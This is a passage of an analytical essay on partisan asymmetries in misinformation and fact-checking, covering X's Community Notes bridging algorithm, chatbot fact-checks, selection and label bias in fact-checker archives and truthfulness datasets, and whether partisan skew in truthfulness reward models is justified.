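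Sharing a story also differs from believing it. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) describes research on 139 news stories that circulated on Twitter in the winter of 2019–20, 37 of which fact-checkers had rated false. The researchers estimated who had seen each story and surveyed Americans about whether they believed it. People across the political spectrum saw false stories, but those at both extremes were more likely to believe them. This pattern differs from the one-sided gap in links, though belief surveys also show a gap.

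To find out whether the shared claims themselves were false, researchers need verdicts on individual posts. Community Notes, a programme on X, produces many of these.

### How the bridging algorithm works

Under X's Community Notes programme, volunteer contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first only contributors can see a note. X shows it to everyone, beneath the post, if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has since adopted a similar system.

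An earlier version relied on a majority of raters. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that this left it vulnerable to partisan coordination, so the company replaced majority rule with a "bridging" algorithm. The new algorithm uses past ratings to estimate a position for every rater and every note. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as follows:

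$$\text{rating} = m + h_{\text{rater}} + q_{\text{note}} + (v_{\text{rater}} \times v_{\text{note}})$$

Here m is the overall average and h is how generous a rater tends to be. The two v terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when both lean the same way. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without data on who is a Democrat or a Republican. The last term, q, is the helpfulness that shared viewpoints cannot explain, and X displays the note only if q is high enough.

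Suppose 100 people rate two notes, 80 of them with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 with a viewpoint of +1. For simplicity, m and h are both zero.

| | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Helpful, all raters | q | v of the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |

Majority rule would favour note A, because the group that likes it is four times as large. The bridging algorithm attributes much of A's support to viewpoint and favours B. Adding many raters from one side should therefore help a partisan note much less than it would in a simple vote.

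*Community Notes* (2025) reports that X publishes about 10% of notes, and points out that the algorithm may neglect claims that are demonstrably true or false but contentious. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got a helpful one, and research showing that accurate notes do worse on polarising subjects such as national elections. If either party's supporters are especially unwilling to accept corrections of their own side, published notes will undercount that party's falsehoods.

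### Notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes to avoid relying on fact-checkers, journalists or academics, who may lean left. They collected 218,382 English-language notes, written between January 2023 and June 2024, that called a post misleading. They inferred each poster's party mainly by applying two methods to the accounts connected to the poster's. When the methods disagreed or one was unavailable, they used a language model to infer the party from the poster's tweets.

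| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Share of the 19,569 helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% | 2.31 |

The first two ratios multiply to give the third. Republicans' posts attracted about one and a half times as many notes, and each of those notes was about one and a half times as likely to reach broad agreement. The odds of reaching it were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts after adjusting for the topic and for the poster's follower count, verified status and number of tweets.

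The gap varied by subject. Republicans wrote 4.5 flagged posts for every one by Democrats on health (81.9% of the total) and 1.8 on the economy (63.7%). The gap also depended on how the team identified users' party. The overall ratio was 2.3, but it was 1.7 with one of the two network methods alone and 2.1 with the other.

To check whether Republicans simply post more on X, the researchers drew a random sample of 474,394 English tweets containing the word "the", from 2014 to 2024. The proportion of Republican users rose considerably after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, but Democrats still posted more. This check is helpful, but most random tweets have few readers, and *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) notes that fact-checking on X concentrates on posts and users with high engagement. If Republicans wrote most of the posts that spread widely,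 they would attract more notes even if both sides were equally accurate. That could explain the first ratio in the table, but not so easily the second, which compares notes after volunteers have written them.

A handful of accounts could also dominate the totals. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.3 runs from about 1.96 to 2.72. If all 19,569 notes were independent, it would run only from about 2.24 to 2.38. The published interval is probably wider because it allows for many notes on the same accounts. Repeated posters evidently matter, but the gap is too large to be due to chance even after allowing for them.

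### The volunteers' choice of posts

*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that contributors write more notes on the other side's posts and give higher ratings to notes from their own side. If most contributors were Democrats, Republicans' posts would attract more notes regardless of accuracy.

Renault and colleagues answer this objection well. If partisan Democrats were inflating the share of notes on Republicans' posts, that share should fall once the bridging algorithm requires agreement among users who usually disagree. Instead, it rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of those rated helpful. The researchers conclude that the makeup of the volunteers cannot explain the pattern.

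But the algorithm can only remove notes, so it can't make up for the ones nobody wrote. For example, each party's supporters might write 1,000 misleading posts, and volunteers might write good notes on 600 of the Republicans' posts and 300 of the Democrats'. If half of the notes in each group win broad agreement, X will display 300 notes on Republicans' posts and 150 on Democrats'. Republicans' posts would get twice as many notes even though both sides wrote the same number of misleading posts and every rater was fair.

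In this example, notes on both sides' posts succeed equally often, but in the real data notes on Republicans' posts succeed more often. The selection explanation can still fit if volunteers also write many notes on Democrats' posts that fail, which lowers the Democratic success rate without changing the number of helpful notes. Joe Biden's account alone attracted 1,011 proposed notes, of which 13 reached helpful status, but leaving it out raises the Democratic success rate only from 6.78% to about 6.84%. For selection to explain the gap, volunteers would have to overlook misleading posts by Democrats and attack accurate ones on a large scale. That is possible, but it is a more complicated explanation than Republicans' posts being misleading more often.

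Which party's posts are singled out on X seems to depend partly on who chooses them. Ordinary users can request a note on a post, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites evidence that these requests disproportionately target Democrats' posts, while contributors more often write about Republicans'. *Request a Note* (2025) considers partisan selection by both groups as one explanation. It also reports that contributors favour posts that the language model GPT rates as more misleading. That would be a good reason for their choices to differ from the requesters', but contributors may also prefer claims that are easy to check.

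A small group also has much of the influence over ratings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings and found that 20% of raters gave roughly 80% of them. The most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest and kept returning to posts by the same authors. When the researchers reran X's published algorithm with different groups of raters, removing even a small fraction of the most active ones substantially changed which notes appeared.

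This makes the verdict on any single post less reliable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use notes as labels in a truthfulness dataset. It affects the party comparison less. The most active raters could create a gap of 2.3 to 1 only if they tilted thousands of notes in the same direction and the algorithm misclassified their partisan ratings as broad agreement.

Some displayed notes also address problems other than a false main claim. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at displayed notes on posts that X's chatbot Grok had judged true. In 37.4% of cases, the note objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail without disputing the central claim. Contributors can also write notes that defend an accurate post, but X's rules prevent the public from seeing them. Community Notes therefore records how many posts from each side volunteers found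 misleading, but it has no comparable count of accurate ones. A ratio of 2.3 to 1 in flagged posts could mean that 2.3% of one side's posts and 1% of the other's are misleading, or 46% and 20%.

### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

Since early 2025, many X users have asked AI bots whether posts are accurate, often by replying with "@grok is this true?" Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million English-language requests made from February to September 2025 to two bots on X: Grok, from Musk's company xAI, and a bot from the search company Perplexity. Both bots rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts by Democratic-leaning accounts.

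People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats, but users of both bots asked more often about Republicans' posts. That counts against the idea that the bots were asked about more Republican falsehoods only because hostile Democrats kept reporting them. Requests for Community Notes follow a different pattern, perhaps because asking a chatbot about a post is not necessarily an accusation. Some people want to confirm a post they like or mock its author.

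The bots are mediocre at judging claims. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren report that a later version of the research, from September 2026, used 188 posts and found that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the fact-checkers with one another. On this evidence, much of the disagreement comes from how hard the posts are to judge.

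The bots' verdicts largely match Community Notes, but *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that the bots rated as true 21–28% of the posts that notes had labelled misleading. Random mistakes of this size would normally make a gap between the parties look smaller, but mistakes that follow a political pattern could make it look larger. Language models may well make such patterned mistakes, because several studies have found that they lean left. Using a language model's verdicts to decide whether a truth-trained reward model is right to favour left-leaning statements would therefore be partly circular. Grok's and Perplexity's matching verdicts on Republicans' posts are also less independent than they seem if both models were trained on similar text.

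Community Notes is also becoming less independent of AI. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that X began allowing AI note writers in September 2025, and that they produced about 18% of helpful notes in the first weeks of January 2026, up from 11% in December. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but software increasingly helps choose which posts get proposed notes. The data from 2023 and 2024 predate this change.

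Wack and Warren provide the largest set of newer verdicts, from 47,899 requests to Grok in January and February 2026. Among the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true, so users' suspicion was a poor guide to falsehood. Only 3.3% of all the questioned posts in the final sample had a displayed Community Note. By topic, the share rated true ranged only from about 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and climate. Determining whether the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' posts persisted into 2026 would require a similar breakdown by party.

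## Who chooses the claims and who labels them

Nearly all the evidence on partisan error, like truthfulness datasets, depends on people deciding which claims to include and which of those to call false. Claim selection and label bias can each make one side look less accurate. A second opinion on every claim can expose wrong labels but not lopsided selection, because every label in a lopsided set may be right. Detecting lopsided selection requires information about the claims that were left out.

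### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a fraction f of the claims one side makes is false. A false claim has a chance s_F of entering a dataset, and a true claim has a chance s_T. The share of false claims in the dataset is then:

$$\text{share false} = \frac{f\,s_F}{f\,s_F + (1-f)\,s_T}$$

If the two chances are equal, they cancel and the dataset shows the real share, f. They usually differ because people who collect falsehoods go looking for them.

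Imagine that the left and the right each make 1,000 claims, and 20% of each side's claims are false. A collector picks 5% of each side's true claims, but 10% of the left's false claims and 30% of the right's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True claims made | 800 | 800 |
| True claims picked | 40 | 40 |
| False claims made | 200 | 200 |
| False claims picked | 20 | 60 |
| Share false in the dataset | 33% | 60% |

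All 160 labels are correct and the two sides are equally accurate, but the right looks almost twice as likely to make errors. A reward model trained on this dataset could reduce its training penalty by giving low scores to anything that sounds right-wing.

Selection can also hide a real difference. Suppose the left and the right each make 1,000 claims, and 10% of the left's and 30% of the right's are false. A curator then takes 50 true and 50 false claims from each side. The dataset includes half of the left's false claims but only a sixth of the right's, so it shows a 50% error rate for both. It provides no evidence about who errs more, and most experiments on truth discernment use the same half-and-half design. The dataset has an advantage as training data, because a claim's political direction doesn't predict whether it is true.

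Rewriting the formula as odds makes it easier to apply to real archives:

$$\frac{\text{false claims in the dataset}}{\text{true claims in the dataset}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{s_F}{s_T}$$

The effect of selection depends only on how many times likelier a fact-checker is to pick a false claim than a true one. If a false claim is six times as likely to be picked, whichever side made it, real error rates of 10% for the left and 30% for the right turn into 40% and 72%. Both figures are far too high, but the odds that a claim from the right is false are still 3.9 times the odds for the left, as they were in reality. A preference for checking suspicious claims therefore creates a partisan gap only if it is stronger for one party's claims than for the other's.

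### What fact-checkers pick

Fact-checkers openly select claims rather than sampling at random. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, says its team can go through only a tiny fraction of what politicians, newspapers and social media users produce. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), such organisations mainly look for claims on matters of public interest by major politicians and media outlets, and claims that might harm people's lives. They also leave some investigations unpublished, which skews the published record further towards falsehoods and clear-cut cases.

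Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes choosing claims by their likely harm, and fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried out the model since 2024. The fact-checkers ask whether a claim creates a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act on it. This is a sensible way to use a newsroom's time, but the resulting archive will contain few harmless falsehoods. If the most dangerous rumours in a given year come mostly from one political side, most of the claims archived that year will too.

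The choice of claims also differs between organisations and over time. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that 28.65% of articles by Snopes, an American site best known for investigating rumours, concerned claims it rated true or mostly true, compared with 10.95% at PolitiFact, which concentrates on politicians. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 PolitiFact verdicts and found that the site increasingly chose false claims after 2016. By 2021 fewer than one in ten of the claims it picked were correct, surely a lower share than among all the claims American politicians made that year.

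The best-known accusation of partisan selection came from Eric Ostermeier, a University of Minnesota political scientist, on the blog Smart Politics (2011). He counted PolitiFact's ratings of current and former officeholders from January 2010 to January 2011.

| Rating | Republicans (191 statements) | Democrats (179 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| False | 26.7% | 10.1% |
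| Barely True | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Half True | 15.7% | 33.0% |
| Mostly True | 16.2% | 26.8% |
| True | 15.2% | 15.6% |

PolitiFact gave one of its two worst ratings to 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier noted that the site did not explain how it selected statements, and quoted its editor, Bill Adair, as saying that the staff check things they are curious about and things they think are wrong. Adair had also compared the totals for each politician to the back of a baseball card, which encourages readers to treat them as a measure of honesty.

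PolitiFact put 74 Republican statements in its two worst categories and 117 in the others, compared with 22 and 157 for Democrats. The odds of a statement landing in the two worst categories were therefore about 4.5 times as high for Republicans. If both parties erred equally often and the ratings were fair, the odds formula implies that PolitiFact's preference for selecting false claims was about 4.5 times as strong for Republicans as for Democrats. A smaller bias combined with a real difference between the parties could produce the same numbers.

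Ostermeier's count does not show which of these happened. MinnPost (2011) replied that proving selection bias would require showing that PolitiFact pursued Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones. The pattern also did not extend to everyone on the right. Among 85 statements by activists, commentators and others who had not held office, PolitiFact gave the two worst ratings to 29% of the conservatives' statements and 31% of the liberals'.

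Similar tallies exist for The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which awards up to four "Pinocchios" for a misleading claim. For his Nation article *Reality Bites Republicans*, the journalist Chris Mooney counted 315 ratings up to 2011. Republicans received more four-Pinocchio ratings than Democrats (33 to 12) but fewer one-Pinocchio ratings (26 to 40). Mooney attributed this to Republicans being more egregiously wrong. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the column, suspected that the cause was the Republican primary season, when the party's candidates were attacking one another.

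Lucas Graves, a journalism researcher who had watched fact-checkers at work, wrote in Columbia Journalism Review in 2013 that they skip what is obviously true, try to avoid opinions and are drawn to outlandish claims. He argued that their archives are therefore a poor measure of overall honesty but a decent way to spot flagrant disregard of established facts. His example was Michele Bachmann, a Republican congresswoman. PolitiFact had checked 59 of her statements and rated 60% of them False or worse, including all of the first 13. Anyone who thinks fact-checkers overlook equally wild claims by Democrats should be able to point to some.

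This seems right about the extremes. It also limits what we can infer about reward models from the archives, because a few politicians with terrible records can account for many of the worst ratings without making the typical right-leaning statement less accurate.

The dispute has changed little since. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reports that PolitiFact rated 68 statements by Republicans and 23 by Democrats in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact said it more often checks the party in power and people who keep making misleading statements. Democrats held the White House and Congress for nearly all of Ostermeier's period, when PolitiFact rated almost equal numbers of statements from each party. *Zero Lies! So Far in 2026, PolitiFact Implies the Democrats NEVER Mangle a Fact* (2026), from the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, counts ratings of officials in the first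 quarter of 2026. PolitiFact had rated 22 of 32 Republican statements Mostly False or worse, and none of 11 Democratic ones. The Democratic sample is small. If a quarter of checked Democratic statements deserved such a rating, which is close to the share in Ostermeier's table, there would be about a 4% chance that none of 11 would receive one.

### Attention to politicians and mentions of them

Counts like these include only people whom fact-checkers chose to examine. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) instead covers every member of Congress between 2018 and 2021 and records how often PolitiFact checked each one. Most members received no checks, and 20% of members received 90% of the checks. Party leaders received about two more checks a year than other members. After adjusting for media coverage, leadership, the quality of the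 sites a member linked to and other factors, being a Republican was associated with 0.03 more checks a year (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16).

Greene and colleagues go too far when they infer that selection is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures derived from fact-checks. They tested how many statements PolitiFact picks from each politician, which corresponds to the denominator of the selection formula, but the share of false claims depends on the mix of true and false statements it picks. The curator who took 50 true and 50 false claims from each side also gave both sides equal attention. The study also leaves out Donald Trump, who was never in Congress but has been the subject of more than 1,000 PolitiFact checks.

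Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, searched for the names of 3,703 politicians in 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023. The odds that a statement mainly mentioned Democrats were 88% higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds that it mainly mentioned Republicans were 26.5% lower.

The study counted the people mentioned in a statement, not those who made it, so this result isn't evidence that Democrats lie more. One false statement, for example, was that John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, rigged polls by oversampling Democrats. Chuai and colleagues then combined the party mentioned with the amount of anger, contempt and disgust in the wording, and found that false statements were on average slightly pro-Republican and true ones slightly pro-Democratic. This measure is crude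 because it relies on a dictionary of emotional words.

A reward model trained on these archives could also learn that sentences mentioning Joe Biden or Nancy Pelosi tend to be false. It would then give low scores to attacks on them, accurate or not, and perhaps to praise of them as well.

Chuai and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the asymmetry comes from fact-checkers' preferences or from a larger supply of right-wing falsehoods. To separate the two, they would need a representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation, which nobody has. Other methods avoid needing such a sample only by assuming part of the answer. Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues (2023) modelled the verdicts of Newtral, a Spanish fact-checker, but their results indicate bias only if one accepts certain assumptions about the parties.

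### Whether the verdicts are right

Unlike selection bias, label bias can be detected by rechecking the claims in the dataset. Suppose again that each side makes 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and that every claim enters the dataset. The labellers catch all the falsehoods but also mark 10% of the right's true claims and 2% of the left's as false. The share of claims labelled false is then 28% for the right and about 22% for the left. A careful recheck would find 96 wrong labels, 80 of them on the right's claims.

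Rechecking a claim assumes that it has a correct verdict. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object that fact-checkers often treat facts as never open to interpretation. They also object that fact-checkers rate predictions about events that have not happened yet and give one rating to a statement that contains several facts. A politician might say that the governor raised taxes twice and drove away thousands of businesses. If the first half is right and the second is disputed, the verdict depends on how much weight the fact-checker gives to each.

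The measured gap between the parties also depends on how researchers group the ratings. Chuai and colleagues counted Half True as false, though they got similar results without the mixed ratings. Applying that rule to Ostermeier's table would make 69% of the Republican statements false and 58% of the Democratic ones. The ratio between the parties would fall from 3 to 1.2, because a third of the Democratic statements were rated Half True.

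In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler's own choice of examples introduced selection effects, since they drew on organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also reported that fact-checkers largely agree with one another. Uscinski (2015) responded in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that shared political bias could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

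A calculation supports Uscinski's logic. Two fact-checkers who each get 10% of true-or-false verdicts wrong, independently, will agree on 82% of claims. If they share a blind spot and get the same 10% wrong, they will agree on every claim. Agreement shows that a verdict does not depend on who wrote it, but it is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct, unless the fact-checkers differ in outlook.

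Lee and colleagues made the largest comparison of verdicts, checking 11,639 Snopes articles against 10,710 from PolitiFact. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%, had a counterpart at PolitiFact. The two sites gave identical ratings to 69.6% of these. The researchers read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction. They attributed nearly all the differences to rating scales, timing, emphasis or slight differences between the claims. For instance, Snopes gave a rating of False to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. PolitiFact rated a similar claim Mostly False because office budgets had gone up, although salaries had not.

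Lee and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, and the two sites do largely agree on the facts of each case. The ratings are a bigger problem for someone who copies them into a dataset, because the sites put 25.8% of the matched claims in different categories even after the researchers merged False with Mostly False and True with Mostly True. The claims that both sites chose are also likely to be famous and fairly clear-cut. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 presidential candidates in which two fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements.

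Fact-checkers also agree well on statements by a single, very prominent speaker. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* compared ratings of Trump's statements during his first presidency. The Washington Post checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked. The two fact-checkers agreed only moderately on how deceptive the statements were, but almost completely on whether they were true.

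### Experts, lay panels and their politics

If fact-checkers lean left, they could all miss the same errors, but there is little direct evidence on their politics. *FACTors* (2025) applied an automatic classifier of political language to fact-checking reports and found that organisations more often leaned left, though a significant number leaned right. This result is hard to interpret because the classifier may label a report left-wing just for debunking a rumour about vaccines or immigrants.

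Even a reliable survey of fact-checkers' votes would not settle whether their verdicts are biased, because someone can vote for a party and still read a budget table correctly. But the 1975 experiment on psychologists' manuscript reviews showed that the worry is reasonable. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian organisation, has three experts work on each verdict. That should catch one person's mistake, but not a leaning or assumption that all three share.

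A politically balanced panel of ordinary people is a more direct remedy. Suppose 80% of people accept a true claim that suits their party and 40% accept one that suits the other party. In a panel of 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, 72% would accept a true left-leaning claim, but only 48% would accept an equally true right-leaning one. With 50 of each, 60% would accept each claim. In the research on Twitter suspensions, a politically balanced panel of laypeople rated news sites. Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm for the same purpose.

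Balancing a panel of labelers by party cancels out their partisan leanings only if those leanings are about equally strong. The matched-information experiments suggest that they are on average, though not necessarily on every issue. Balance also doesn't correct mistakes that both sides make. Many truthfulness datasets are designed to test for such mistakes, so a lay panel would mislabel some of the most useful items. Specialists can better judge whether a medicine works, while a balanced panel can better show whether one party would find the wording of a verdict unfair. It would make sense to use both and record where they disagree.

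### Where truthfulness datasets get their claims

Developers can collect real-world false claims or have people or machines make them up. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 fact-checking datasets. Ten contained real-world false claims, and eight of those took them from fact-checkers' articles, so their contents depend on which claims fact-checkers chose to check. The other six used falsehoods that somebody had generated or paraphrased.

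Real falsehoods are also harder to label. Glockner and colleagues studied 100 misleading claims and found 75 that a text-based system could in principle handle. Fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted only 20 of these. They had mostly traced claims to their sources and shown that the sources were unreliable or did not support them. For example, nobody had published a document saying that COVID-19 vaccines would not kill half a million sharks, so the fact-checkers had to work out that the rumour rested on a mistaken assumption about an ingredient. In five cases they rejected a claim because no trusted evidence supported it, which leaves more room for judgement than a contradiction does.

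The four datasets in the MIT experiment avoided fact-checkers' archives, but each involved choices about what to include.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, according to *TriEval* (2026). To draw false answers out of language models, it concentrates on common misconceptions, which appear often in the human text that models imitate. In the formula's terms, a widespread myth had a good chance of selection and an obscure error had almost none. The choice of myths could introduce a political pattern even if every answer is correct. For example, an author who finds anti-vaccine beliefs more striking than exaggerated fears of genetically modified food will write more questions about vaccines. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that TruthfulQA also contains some wrong or outdated reference answers.

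FEVER's annotators turned sentences from Wikipedia into claims, then altered those claims to produce false ones. One false claim is that Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network, broadcasts in English. Errors like this have no obvious political slant. Wikipedia's editors had already narrowed the subject matter by deciding which people and events deserved articles and what to write about them. The annotators' habits also affected the wording, such as the frequent use of "only" in false claims.

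For SciQ, crowd workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on science textbooks. Few sources are more neutral than school science, but textbooks cover some questions that divide the American parties, such as global warming, on which one party accepts the scientific answer more readily than the other.

Language models selected and labelled the statements in the fourth dataset, the generated facts. Fulay and colleagues prompted them for non-political statements that were not opinions, grouped the results into 2,000 clusters of similar statements and took one true and one false statement from each. If the sample the researchers read was typical, between 200 and 400 of the 4,000 statements were not clearly true or false, and the labels on those rest only on a language model's output.

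The team's pairing of the statements rules out one possible source of a political pattern, which is a reward model learning to give low scores to a whole subject. In TruthfulQA, FEVER and SciQ, the true and false answers in a pair respond to the same question or concern the same topic, so scoring the subject low wouldn't help the model tell them apart. The team paired the generated statements at random, but the clusters contain as many true statements as false ones on each subject.

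Other datasets lack this protection. TopicMisinfo, a set of 160 claims described in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), has 11 false claims and 3 true ones about illegal immigration. It has 3 false claims and 5 true ones about weather and climate. Training a reward model on random pairs of these claims would teach it that sentences about illegal immigration are usually false.

Mixing sources can do similar damage. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on people that began with 200 political headlines, half of them false. The false ones all came from fact-checking sites, while 62% of the true ones came from the news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press. That may be harmless in the experiment, but a model trained on such a set could learn to reward news-agency style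 and penalise any outlet or party that writes differently.

### What an audit would have to count

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit that counts the political direction of true and false items across these four datasets. The MIT team searched for political topics and removed the examples it found, including 77 from TruthfulQA on the domestic economy, 40 on health care and 27 on drugs. Topic counts show how much political content a dataset contains, but not which side it favors. To measure that, an auditor would have to decide which side would welcome the true answer to each item and which side would welcome the false one, then compare four totals: true and false items that suit the left, and true and false items that suit the right.

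Topic lists also miss questions that divide the parties without looking political. Fulay and colleagues gave their language models a list that included taxes, policing and the environment, but not religion, evolution or genetically modified food. It would be more thorough to ask a sample of Democrats and Republicans the questions and record which answers differ by party. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, which is few enough to do this.

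The four totals would describe the dataset but not explain how it came to be that way. Estimating how likely a claim was to be selected requires a record of the claims that were considered and rejected, which datasets seldom include. Greene and colleagues similarly recommend that fact-checkers document every statement they evaluate and add checks on a random sample of politicians.

Where possible, it is simpler to include every claim than to choose among them. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) avoids hand-picked questions by including every motion that the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments voted on in a given period. Parliamentary motions are mostly policy statements with no true or false label, so they could not be used to train a truthfulness reward. But a dataset builder could apply the same method to factual claims, for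 example by checking every one made in a randomly chosen week of debates.

The labels need a separate audit that records who assigned each one, how often labellers with different politics disagreed, and whether the answer has since become outdated.

The small number of political items will limit any audit of a mostly apolitical dataset. If 40 items divide the parties and the true answer suits the left in half of them, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 15 percentage points. An auditor could rule out a large imbalance in how such items are chosen, but not a small one.

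## The argument from human error to reward scores

Suppose a careful audit of claims and labels confirmed that one side's political claims are more often false. That would still leave open whether a reward model is right to give that side lower scores. Someone who thinks so could argue in four steps:

1. One side asserts more falsehoods.
2. A truthfulness reward should lower the score of falsehoods.
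3. It will therefore lower that side's average score.
4. So a skew against that side is accurate rather than biased.

Fulay and colleagues studied the subject partly because of earlier research on partisan differences in susceptibility to misinformation. They call the skew a bias and suggest that making a model truthful may conflict with making it unbiased. If the four-step argument is sound, these goals don't conflict, because the skew is part of being truthful.

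### Factual claims scored one at a time

The argument is valid when a reward model individually scores a representative set of factual claims. If 15 of 100 claims from the left and 30 of 100 from the right are false, a perfect truthfulness reward that gives true claims 1 point and false claims 0 would average 0.85 for the left and 0.70 for the right. The whole gap comes from the right's 15 extra false claims, and a true claim scores the same whichever side makes it.

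A real reward model may also mark down right-leaning claims for reasons unrelated to their truth. The skew then has two parts:

$$\text{skew} = D\,(f_{\text{right}} - f_{\text{left}}) + b$$

D is the number of points a claim loses for being false, each f is the share of a side's claims that are false, and b is how much lower a right-leaning claim scores than an equally true left-leaning one. The four-step argument justifies only the skew that comes from the difference in error rates, which is D multiplied by that difference. If false claims lose two points and the error rates are 15% for the left and 30% for the right, the justified skew is 0.3 points. If the measured skew were 0.5, the difference in error rates would not justify the remaining 0.2.

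The first step depends on the share of each side's claims that are false, rather than the number. Suppose the left makes 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and the right makes 400, 120 of them false. The left has made more false claims, but the right will have the lower average score because 30% of its claims are false, compared with 20% of the left's. The Community Notes ratio of 2.3 to 1 compares numbers of flagged posts, so it does not give these shares.

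The claims must also be representative. If collectors are especially likely to pick one side's falsehoods, the dataset will exaggerate that side's error rate, as the selection formula shows. The first step has reasonable support for American claims that went viral or caught a fact-checker's attention in 2019 and 2020, but much less for everything people on each side say.

TwinViews, the set of paired sentences in the MIT test, does not meet this condition, because its sentences were written by a language model, not sampled from public debate. If Republicans shared many false stories about voting machines, that would not make any of these sentences false. To apply the argument to TwinViews, someone would have to count the false sentences on each side, but most of the sentences recommend a policy rather than state a fact.

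### Policy statements and their factual premises

"Paid family leave should be voluntary" is a typical policy statement. Suppose everyone who agrees with it also believes that Democrats stole the 2020 election. Their error about the election does not make them wrong about family leave, so it is no reason for a truthfulness reward to give the statement a lower score.

This objection holds even if policy statements can be true or false. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi notes that few philosophers now deny that moral statements can be true or false. If there is a correct answer about family leave, we still cannot find it by checking what supporters of family leave think about voting machines.

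The natural reply is that policies rest partly on factual premises, so a false premise weakens the case for the policy. In an example of Joshi's, two people share the principle that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. One supports a higher minimum wage, expecting it to raise poor workers' pay. The other opposes it, expecting employers to replace those workers with machines. Only evidence about wages and jobs could settle their disagreement, and Joshi points out that economists have not settled it.

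How well this reply applies depends on how strong the evidence is and whether the recommendation needs the premise. It applies best to climate change. "We should not cut emissions, because humans are not warming the planet" contains a false claim and deserves a low score. "A carbon tax is a bad idea, because poor households spend more of their income on fuel" is consistent with the science and raises a separate concern about who pays. Others might oppose the tax because they would rather subsidise nuclear power. A reward model that gave all these arguments low scores would penalise opposition to the tax as if it always depended on denying climate change.

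Tariffs are less clear-cut. When a politician says that foreigners will pay the whole tariff and prices at home will not rise, that is a factual claim, and economists have ample evidence against it. But someone might accept higher prices and support a steel tariff so that the country can build warships without depending on imports. The evidence on prices shows what that policy would cost, but it does not refute that position.

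The tariff example also shows the danger of judging a policy by its supporters. When Republicans turned from free trade to tariffs, the evidence on who pays for tariffs stayed the same. If a reward model inferred a sentence's truth from which party favours it, that shift would have changed its score for "tariffs protect American jobs" for reasons unrelated to jobs.

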